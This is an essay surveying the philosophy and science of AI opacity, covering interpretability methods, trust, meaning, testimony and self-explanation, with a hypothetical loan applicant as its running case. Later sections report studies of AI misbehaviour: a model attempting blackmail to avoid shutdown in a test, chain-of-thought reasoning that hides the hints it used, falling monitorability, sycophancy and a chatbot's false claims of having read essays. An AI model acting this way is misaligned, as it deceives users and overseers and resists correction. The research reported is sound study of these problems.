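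When several traditional models did equally well on tests, scientists could reject some of them by checking whether they represented the subject properly. Duede thinks the opacity of deep learning models largely prevents this.

It also underlies his claim that a network is neither an instrument nor an expert. Saliency maps are no substitute for the reasons an expert can give, because they only estimate how the output would change if the input did. Scientists do not assess a colleague's argument by estimating how she would have answered a slightly different question.

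Networks do seem to differ from both instruments and experts, but this shows that the justification for relying on a network has a different source, not that it is weaker. AlphaFold's users have blind tests, confidence scores whose accuracy they can measure, and a steady supply of new experiments, which is more than many users of hand-written software have. Duede's worry about unusual cases also applies to them, though they can see which kinds of protein the tests have covered. Outside science there is often less evidence. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so SmartCredit's record leaves out the people with the most reason to complain about it.

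### Trust and reliance

Many philosophers think that trust involves more than relying on something that works. A person whose alarm clock fails is annoyed, but if a friend who promised to wake her forgets, she may feel let down. Duede reports two arguments that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Joshua Hatherley holds that trusting someone means believing that she has your interests at heart and acts accordingly, and that a network cannot have your interests at heart or act out of concern for them. Mark Ryan argues that a network has no emotions and that nobody can hold it responsible for its outputs.

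Warren von Eschenbach argued in 2021 that trust requires transparency. People are entrusting AI with important things such as their health and safety, and he thinks they cannot judge whether it deserves that trust if they cannot see how it reaches its conclusions. He also doubts that methods for explaining networks make the networks much clearer to most people. He therefore suggests that people should place their trust in the whole arrangement of developers, users, institutions and rules around a system, and should make that arrangement more trustworthy.

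His first claim is too strong if it applies to trust in general. Patients trust surgeons whose reasoning they could not follow, and people often need trust most when they cannot check. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, which a climber can have towards a rope. On that view, someone who inspects every step is no longer trusting. Transparency would not satisfy Hatherley or Ryan either, since MYCIN could display all its rules but had no concern for the patient.

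Von Eschenbach's suggestion about institutions is more promising, because institutions include people who can deserve trust. A surgeon's patient can ask questions, get a second opinion, and complain to a regulator that can stop the surgeon from practising. Lucie might reasonably trust a bank that published SmartCredit's error rates for applicants like her, let an outsider test the model, and gave an employee the power to overrule it. She would need to know that these safeguards existed and worked, but she would not need to follow the model's procedure herself.

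*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* applies a similar idea to research. Humphreys had feared that machines would push scientists out of the centre of science. The paper treats this as a question of control and takes two conditions from the philosophy of technology. Tracking requires a system to respond to people's reasons for using it, and tracing requires a designer or operator to understand the system well enough to answer for the results. Scientists can meet both conditions to some degree without reading the weights, by choosing the data, deciding which errors matter most and testing the outputs against what they know.

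Scientists who control a model in these ways can still be wrong about what it has learned, as the developers of the melanoma network were about the rulers. Duede finds some hope in methods that observe and experiment on the network itself, as scientists do with nature. He thinks these methods are still immature but could eventually give people a new kind of reason to believe a model, different from their reasons for believing an instrument or an expert.

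## Reading the inside of a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability observe and experiment on trained networks. They try to work out a network's procedure from its weights and internal activity, much as an engineer might reconstruct a program's source code from the instructions a processor runs. An account of that procedure should distinguish between networks that produce the same outputs in different ways, which Shapley values and counterfactual explanations do not.

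It might also help Lucie where experiments on her file cannot. Deleting the French film fans from her file would show whether they lowered her score, but not what part they played in SmartCredit's calculation. Suppose researchers found a pattern of internal activity that appeared for film fans, student discounts and shared flats. They could suspect that the network was detecting recent students, and then suppress the pattern to see whether her score rose.

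### Features and superposition

Looking for the inputs that make a single unit respond often fails to show what the unit represents. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) explains that single units in language models typically respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers suspect that this is partly because a network represents more concepts than it has units, which they call superposition. They therefore look for features, which are directions in the activity of many units.

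A layer with two units can illustrate the idea. Suppose it has to record three facts about an applicant, and training has given each fact its own pair of values:

| Fact | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1 | 0 |
| Low income | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recent student | −0.5 | −0.87 |

No label fits unit 1 well, because it responds to all three facts. But if we plot each fact's pair of values as an arrow, the three arrows point 120 degrees apart. A later layer can check for a fact by multiplying the two units' activity by that fact's values, adding the results and turning negative totals into 0. For an applicant whose only problem is a low income, this gives about 1 for low income and 0 for the other two facts.

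If she also has late payments, the pairs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each of her two facts is only 0.5. If all three facts apply, the pairs cancel out and the layer records nothing. Superposition therefore works well only when few of the possible facts apply at once. That is a reasonable assumption for language, since most sentences are unrelated to most subjects.

### Sparse autoencoders

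Researchers don't know a real network's directions in advance, so they train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find them. It takes in the first network's activity x, turns it into a much longer list of feature values f, and tries to rebuild x from that list. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity and no feature value is negative. The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second penalises using many features at once. People then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

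In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for legal language. The following year another Anthropic team extracted up to 34 million features from a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in several languages. When the researchers held this feature at a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

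However, labels that look sensible are weak evidence. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The features scored about as well on automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained models did. Similarly, some saliency maps had looked convincing even after researchers randomised a network's weights. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported the same year that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and said they would give the technique lower priority. Researchers therefore need to show that a feature affects the output, as the Golden Gate Bridge experiment did.

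### Tracing one output

People need to know how a network's features work together, as well as which features it has. *Circuit Tracing* introduces a method for studying this and demonstrates it on an 18-layer language model. In a companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues then apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

The researchers built a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the units that process information at each position in the text. For the text being studied, they reused the original model's attention, which moves information between positions. Wherever the replacement's activity differed from the original's, they added a correction that nobody can interpret. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and removed the connections that made little difference. The result is an attribution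 graph, a diagram of the steps behind one output.

The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model returned the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, it returned "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although Texas appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

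### How the model adds 36 and 59

The same method revealed a procedure for addition that differs from the one children learn at school. Given 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activating a feature for sums near 92. The other used only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths gave 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

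When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the calculation again within this conversation and found the same features as before. The network had combined the 6 and the 9, but they found no step in which it carried a 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add in a separate way. A model's explanation is therefore not enough to establish how it reached an answer.

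The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no sums. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal first appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. The researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, and the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Only the last digit changed, as we would expect from the account of the two paths.

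People could also check the account against the model's mistakes. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the last digit settles the answer. With a worse estimate, the model would usually miss by exactly 10. A child who forgets to carry also misses by 10, but only on sums that need a carry, whereas a bad estimate could spoil any sum. Someone who knows the procedure can therefore predict what kinds of mistakes to look for, which they could not do from a record of correct answers alone.

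### How much of a model the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in those they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. An experienced researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand one graph, and longer to test it.

The method also cannot show steps that work by changing what the network's attention picks out, because the researchers treated attention as fixed. One such step was important when the model gave the opposite of "small" in French. The researchers also warn that their tools could easily miss a mechanism that matters for safety, so finding nothing wrong is weak evidence that a model is safe.

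### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a different approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Instead of breaking activity down into millions of unlabelled features, they looked for directions that already correspond to words. A language model ends each step by turning its final activity into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The researchers asked how a small change in activity at an earlier layer would, on average, affect those scores. In symbols, they computed

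J = E[∂h_final / ∂h]

where h is the activity at the earlier layer, h_final is the activity at the last layer, and E stands for the average over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying any activity by J, and then applying the model's own final step, gives a ranked list of the words that this activity tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such rates of change.

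For the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the phrase nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried such swaps on 50 questions that also required an unstated step. The answer changed to match the new concept in 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

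These concepts make up a small part of the network's activity. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 of the directions were active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in that activity. That figure does not measure how much of the network's behaviour they explain. In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues split the network's representation of an unstated concept into the part the lens could capture and the part it could not. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases, while swapping the much larger second part changed it in 28 per cent.

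Other behaviour hardly depended on these concepts. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active directions at each position across most of the middle layers, the model failed almost all the questions that involved an unstated step. It still classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. When the model was given a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the task was to name the language or continue the text. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model called the language French but kept writing in Spanish. Finding a concept in a network's activity therefore does not show that the network is using it for the task at hand.

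Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts with the small part of a person's brain activity that she can describe and control. The paper takes no position on whether the models have experiences. Its results matter here because they can change what people conclude from a test.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's email assistant and found messages showing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. After the researchers suppressed those and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13. Its original record therefore depended partly on signs that the situation was a test, which the record alone could not have shown. This made the record a poor guide to what the model might do in a real company.

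Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching these concepts is enough to catch bad behaviour, since a well-practised behaviour might bypass them. The lens also detects only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary. It shows which concepts are active but not how they are related, and some of its lists make no sense. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is almost entirely noise, and the researchers do not know whether the lens is failing or there is nothing to find.

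### Several circuits for one behaviour

Networks trained for the same task can learn different procedures. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network added numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It represented each number as an angle and combined the angles with formulas from trigonometry, such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Later that year Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that other networks trained on clock addition used a second method, which they called the pizza algorithm. It places the two numbers on a circle, finds their midpoint, and gets the sum from the midpoint's direction from the centre. If the numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is the centre itself and has no direction. A network's confidence therefore follows a different pattern under each method, and the researchers could use these patterns to tell the methods apart.

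Differences of this kind are a reason to look inside networks. Several accounts fitting the same network would be more troubling. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks trained on simple rules, such as returning 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough for them to check every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits (subsets of a network's connections) could reproduce its behaviour perfectly. A single circuit could also have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm could match the network's internal activity.

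Larger networks have similar problems. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same activity from Llama 3 8B, changing just the random starting weights, and found that the autoencoders shared only about 30 per cent of their features. The Jacobian lens has more word directions than the activity has dimensions, so there are many ways to break the same activity down into words. Gurnee and colleagues choose a breakdown that uses few words.

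Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict and control a network. Someone who wants to know the actual reason for a decision does need one. If two circuits both reproduced Lucie's 550 and only one involved the film fans, the bank could not honestly tell her that the film fans had counted against her.

### Prediction, intervention and compression

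Whether any of these accounts amounts to understanding depends on what people should be able to do with it. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner hold that understanding comes in degrees. A person understands something to the extent that she can roughly predict it without exact calculation, answer a wide range of questions about it, and intervene on it or describe how to.

Researchers have had the most success with intervention. Besides changing capitals and counting legs, Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit" or "green" before the second line of 25 rhyming poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. But to make the model return a synonym instead of an opposite, they had to set the relevant features to six times their usual strength. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that an intervention can also work by activating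 a path that the network does not normally use. A successful intervention therefore shows that people can steer a network, but not necessarily how the network works when nobody interferes.

Prediction has succeeded mostly on narrow tasks. The two paths for addition suggest which mistakes to expect, but Gurnee and colleagues cannot say in advance whether a given task will depend on the concepts their lens finds.

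In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. He uses this standard to ask what networks understand about the world, but it also applies to people studying a network. For example, a table of last digits and a rough estimate cover all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in a few lines. A replacement model with 30 million features offers very little compression in a form a person could hold in mind. Researchers get readable diagrams by pruning the graphs and grouping features by hand, but they lose detail each time.

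A whole network may have no short description. Freeborn argues that networks often have a "fractured understanding", spread over fragments that each work in a limited range. If so, better tools would give people many more local accounts like the one for addition, but no general account that ties them together.

### Mechanisms in biology

Kästner and Crook argued in 2024 that AI researchers should look for mechanisms the way life scientists do. Biologists divide an organism into parts, find out what each part does, and disturb the parts to learn how they work together. They understand a great deal about cells, although no biologist understands every molecule in one. On this view, a partial account of a network can be real knowledge, and different people can hold different pieces of it.

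Researchers have a large advantage over biologists because they can record every number in a network and repeat any run exactly. But biologists can see the boundaries of cells under a microscope, whereas Lindsey and colleagues admit that their notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta is less optimistic about complex models. Writing about networks that neuroscientists use to model the brain, she argued that even if people could write down a trained network's equations, the equations would be too long and tangled to give much understanding. Crook and Kästner reply that she confuses understanding a model with using it to understand something else. A neuroscientist wants to understand the brain, and a model that is hard to understand may still help. This is a good reply for neuroscience, but it doesn't help Lucie, who needs to understand the model itself.

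### Fazi and the chess grandmasters

In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2021) doubts that people can translate a network's procedure into human terms at all. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, relies on patterns of pixels that nobody would have thought of. She calls human and machine abstractions incommensurable, a term that the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend used for scientific theories with no common measure. She argues that people and machines share no experience that could ground a translation, so people who look inside the network may find nothing to translate.

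The addition case shows that a network's procedure can differ from the human one and still be easy to follow. Features for Texas, or for opposites in several languages, also seem close to human concepts. But this evidence is biased towards familiar ideas, because researchers publish the graphs they can read and the Jacobian lens can find only concepts that have a word. Fazi's argument may hold for much of the activity that neither method explains.

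A better test is whether people can learn a concept they did not already have. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues published a study of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They searched its internal activity for concepts, represented as directions, that distinguished its choices in certain positions. They kept the concepts that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that human games did not seem to contain. They then asked four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, to solve positions that illustrated these concepts. The players studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, then tried new positions based on the same concepts.

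All four players did better on the new positions than they had at the start. The researchers called the study preliminary, and four players are too few to show how large the effect is or to rule out that practice helped. The result is still evidence against the claim that people cannot learn such concepts.

Fazi can reply that translation differs from interpretation, a distinction she takes from Kuhn. Someone can learn to use a foreign term that has no equivalent in her own language. The grandmasters learned from examples of AlphaZero's play without needing a definition, much as a child learns a word by hearing it used. They may have learned to use a new chess idea without being able to say what it was.

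## Outputs in words, and machines that explain themselves

A language model can supply a reason for any answer it gives. Its output is text, so people can read it and type questions about it. Suppose Lucie's bank replaces SmartCredit with a language model, which processes her file and outputs a sentence saying that the bank cannot lend to her because her card debt is high for her income. The bank had to explain the score of 550 to her, but she understands this sentence as soon as she reads it. If she asks why the debt outweighed her steady job, she gets an answer to that too.

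The sentence could still mislead her. It might misstate her debt, or state it correctly even though the debt played no part in the refusal. Some philosophers also doubt that the sentence means anything, or that anyone has told her anything.

### Where the words get their meaning

Cappelen and Dever describe a short program that tests whether a number is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller number from 2 upwards. When it prints "5009 is a prime number", the code explains why the output is about primes, because a prime is a number with no such divisors. Nobody can explain in this way why SmartCredit's output is about credit. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for the explanation in SmartCredit's weights to looking for a banknote's value in its threads, when the value comes from how people use the banknote.

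They defend externalism about meaning, which is separate from externalism about justification. On this view, what words are about depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke gave the best-known version. Parents name a baby Richard Feynman, their friends pick up the name, and it spreads from person to person. Someone far along this chain can refer to Feynman even if she knows only that he was a physicist. Kripke thought each person in the chain must intend to use the name for the same man as the person she learned it from.

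SmartCredit has no such intentions, so Cappelen and Dever appeal instead to its training, which fitted its outputs to the labels that people had given old files. They argue that this history ties the outputs to the property of being high risk. In their example, a mischievous programmer makes a program for checking moles print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder", but the program still detects cancer because its training made it a medical detector.

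It is harder to settle exactly what the outputs are about. If the programmer mislabelled three of the files, the outputs might be about high risk, or about being either high risk or one of those three people. Cappelen and Dever propose choosing the interpretation from which the system's users would learn most. The same output could then mean different things at two banks with different customers, which is odd if the output is treated as a score, though less so if it is treated as a tool.

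Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to language models. These models learn from text written by people whose words have a history connecting them with the world. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the models' words to refer too, even if the models cannot grasp that history.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) rejects this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that when a person says a bat is stuck in the window, her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They extend the point to all words, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. They also argue that language models cannot have such intentions, so the models' outputs have no meaning. If an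 ant left a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence, a passer-by would read it as one, but the ant would have said nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning that readers supply "ersatz meaning", and they accept that people can gain knowledge by supplying it.

Cappelen and Dever suggest that a name in a system's output refers to whatever was the main source of the information associated with it in training. One objection is that if the main source for "Muhammad" was a famous boxer, a bank's language model that told a different Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. An externalist could reply that the customer's own file is a more direct source than anything in the training text, but the principle would then have to include sources outside training.

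Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably lack the intentions to communicate that many philosophers think meaning requires, but argue that sentences can have meaning without them. In one example, a doctor points at a hospital room and tells the nurse that "she" needs her medication in two hours. The doctor does not know that the patients have swapped rooms or that his watch has stopped. The nurse gives the drug to the wrong patient at the wrong time, but can fairly claim to have followed his instructions, because the public meaning of his words differed from what he had in mind.

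The example shows that words can mean something other than what the speaker intended, but the doctor did at least intend to give an instruction in English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that some intention of this kind is still necessary for meaning. Stone and Stojnić have a stronger argument, based on how people criticise chatbots. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It claimed to be reading "every word" and quoted lines she had never written, although it had not retrieved the essays. Anyone who calls those claims false is treating them as meaningful.

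Both sides can therefore accept that Lucie may read the bank's sentence as a claim about her debt and check it against her statements. But neither theory of meaning explains how the model reached its decision. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the concern that externalism may make reference "look too thin", as if it were only a historical link between a word and an object. The word "debt" could have such a link to Lucie's debt whether or not the debt affected the refusal.

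### Whether anyone has told her

When a loan officer tells Lucie that her debt is too high, she can take the officer's word for it. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) identifies three reasons why philosophers usually deny that a machine can give its word. They think a machine has no intentions, that nobody can judge it as a rational and responsible speaker, and that people can rely on it but not trust it. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", though she accepts that passengers can learn departure times from them.

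Sparrow and Flenady's *The Testimony Gap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something commits the speaker to defending it and behaving accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and leave. The child has said the sentence without taking on the commitments that come with it. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot be responsible for what they do, and so cannot be responsible for what they assert, which creates a "testimony gap" alongside Matthias's responsibility gap. They conclude that a machine's statements can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

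People can have reason to believe a machine's output even when nobody vouches for it, as they do with a thermometer reading. But a thermometer measures only temperature, and people can test whether it does so accurately. A chatbot answers questions about medicine, train times and contract law in the same confident prose, and a good record on one subject is weak evidence of its reliability on another. People who cannot check its record have more need of someone who will take responsibility for what it says.

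An institution can close the gap by accepting the machine's words as its own, and a court or tribunal can make it do so. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. When Moffatt sought a refund, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. Lucie is in a similar position if her bank sends her the model's sentence on the bank's letterhead.

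Other conversations have no such institution behind them. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating a chatbot as a proxy for its makers does not solve the problem, and that either chatbots do not really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, prefer an intermediate category, "proto-assertion", which they base on how the ability to assert things develops. Freiman proposes the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that state something and seem to the listener like a person's words, but that no other person directly helps to generate or deliver. These terms describe the situation well, but they do not give Lucie anyone to complain to.

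### Chain of thought

The most common way to get a language model to explain itself is to have it write out its working before its answer. This text is called a chain of thought. It can affect the answer because the model produces each new word from all the text so far, including its own. To multiply 47 by 36, for example, a model might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, and then add them to get 1,692. Companies now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought, largely by rewarding them for correct final answers.

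Unlike an explanation from LIME, chain of thought can be part of the procedure that produces the answer. But each word of it also depends on internal activity that is not in the text, so the text may leave out something that decided the answer or include steps that made no difference. Users often see even less because, as Stone and Stojnić note, the chain of thought may be summarised before it reaches them.

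Researchers test its faithfulness by changing something and watching the answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut the working short, inserted mistakes into it, or reworded it. If a model gives the same answer whatever happens to its working, the working probably did not produce the answer. Another common test uses hints:

1. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
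2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its working mentions the hint.

Models sometimes switch answers by chance, so the count needs a correction. Suppose researchers ask 100 questions with four options each. After they add the hints, the model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to one of the other two options 6 times. If chance switches are spread evenly across these three options, about 3 of the 30 switches to the hinted option happened by chance, and the hint caused the other 27. If the model's working mentions the hint in 9 cases, the corrected rate is 9/27, or about 33 per cent, rather than 9/30, or 30 per cent.

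Miles Turpin and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one test, they gave the models several worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions. Across 13 tasks, the biases the researchers introduced lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. Asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible, a model biased towards "implausible" explained that the phrase belonged to another sport. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

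Those models are long out of date, and reasoning models do better. In 2025 James Chua and Owain Evans found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 described the influence of a hint 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for an otherwise similar model without the extra training. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got lower figures that year with six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it used the hint, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. The working that left out the hint was longer on average than the working that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omission.

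Chen and colleagues also tested whether further training would make Claude's written reasoning more faithful. Rewarding correct answers on difficult tasks helped at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

Planted hints are artificial, but researchers have also found unfaithful working without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions in separate conversations, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but in only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its working.

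### What the working leaves out

Results from 2026 show that the figures depend heavily on the model and on which text people read. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran the hint test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, and they acknowledged hints at rates from about 40 to 90 per cent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined about 10,500 cases where such models had followed a misleading hint. In 55 per cent of them, the working referred to the hint but the final answer did not. The reverse happened in fewer than 1 per cent. A bank that showed Lucie only the final answer would often leave out the more informative text.

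The measurements are rough. Another paper from 2026 classified the same texts in three ways and got overall rates of about 70, 74 and 83 per cent, because people disagree about what counts as acknowledging a hint. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports a deeper criticism by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how it works inside. A hint test can show that the working left something out, but not that working which mentions the hint is otherwise accurate. To check that, researchers need to look inside the model, as they did with the sum 36 + 59.

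A model may also have little to write about a simple hint, just as a person may not mention that she copied a phone number from a screen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the test in 2025 with hints so complicated that a model could hardly use them without working through them in writing. The models then almost always mentioned them. Written working may therefore be most informative about difficult tasks, where the model depends on it, and least informative about quick judgements. Unfortunately, a refusal based on something like Lucie's taste in films could easily be a quick judgement.

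For this reason, many researchers now measure monitorability, which is how well a reader can tell from a model's written reasoning whether it behaved in a certain way. *Lie to Me* distinguishes this from faithfulness and describes earlier work in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors. Conversely, reasoning that contains false steps can still reveal that a model looked up the answers to a test.

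OpenAI published a set of monitorability tests in December 2025 and found that people or programs could detect much more by reading a model's working than by looking only at its actions and final answers. Longer working was usually more revealing. But in September 2026, OpenAI said that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. The improvement from older models to reasoning models therefore did not establish a lasting trend, and readers have to find out how far they can rely on each new model's working.

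### Reports of internal states

People sometimes ask a model about its internal state instead of its reasons for an answer. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) points out that people treat AI systems as informants about facts but dismiss whatever the systems report about themselves. It argues that this practice is inconsistent, whether or not the systems have inner states worth reporting. One reply is that people can check a model's claim about rivers against a map, but for a long time they had no way to check its claims about itself.

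*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) traced such claims through the training of two families of language models, using 66 intermediate versions and about 90,000 samples of text. The standard denial, in which a model describes itself as an AI without feelings, was rare in the huge collections of text used at the start of training but common in the much smaller set of example dialogues that developers used later. Further training on people's preferences then suppressed other answers. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has no feelings, and a claim to have feelings would also be poor evidence if developers had trained the model to make it.

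Šekrst concludes that a self-report can be evidence of a state only if, roughly, the words refer to that state and the state helps cause them. Researchers can test the causal condition by creating a state in the model and asking the model about it.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether a model could notice a concept injected into its internal activity. He found the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In a successful trial, the model replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the most favourable settings. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice one. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions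 to which the right answer was no, to rule out that the injections made the model say yes to any question. The model often reported the injection before it had written anything about the concept, so in those trials it could not have inferred the injection from its own text.

In 2026 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment with large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened but could not reliably identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The same year, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a smaller model almost always denied that a concept had been injected, although its internal activity contained signs of the injection. After they gave the model accurate information about how such introspection might work, its detection rate rose from less than 1 per cent to nearly 40 per cent,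 while false alarms rose by less than one percentage point. A model's failure to report a state is therefore weak evidence that the state is absent.

Another control tests whether a model's reports about itself draw on information that an outsider lacks. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Mahowald asked 21 open models which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared the replies with the probabilities that the models assigned to the sentences. A model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. In this task, the models' reports seemed to draw on general knowledge of language rather than special access to themselves.

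The experiment closest to Lucie's case was more encouraging. In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between things such as flats, holidays and loans by giving each feature a particular weight. The researchers picked the weights at random, so the models could not work them out from common sense, and the training examples contained only the choices, not the weights. When asked, the models could report roughly how much weight they gave each feature. Practice made these reports more accurate, even for choices the models had not practised on. A bank could check its own model's stated reasons by comparing them with how the model's decisions change when the bank alters applicants' files.

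### What fluent explanations do to readers

Most readers won't see the results of such tests, so they have to judge an explanation by how it reads. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this. They asked language models multiple-choice and short-answer questions and calculated the probability each model assigned to its own answer. They then showed people the model's explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

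People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. If a model is right about 60 per cent of the time on a certain kind of question and assigns its answers a probability of about 60 per cent, but readers think it is right 80 per cent of the time, the explanations have not conveyed the uncertainty in the model's probabilities. Those probabilities also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than readers did. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

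When the researchers changed the explanations to express doubt whenever the model's probability was low, both problems shrank. Fluent prose need not mislead if its wording reflects the model's chances of being right. But developers have an incentive to please users, and Stone and Stojnić describe research in which raters often preferred a convincing answer that supported their mistake to one that disappointed them.

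In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. Explanations of simpler models had a similar effect in earlier experiments. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself, both of which gave them something to check. A smooth, consistent explanation without sources may give readers nothing to check.

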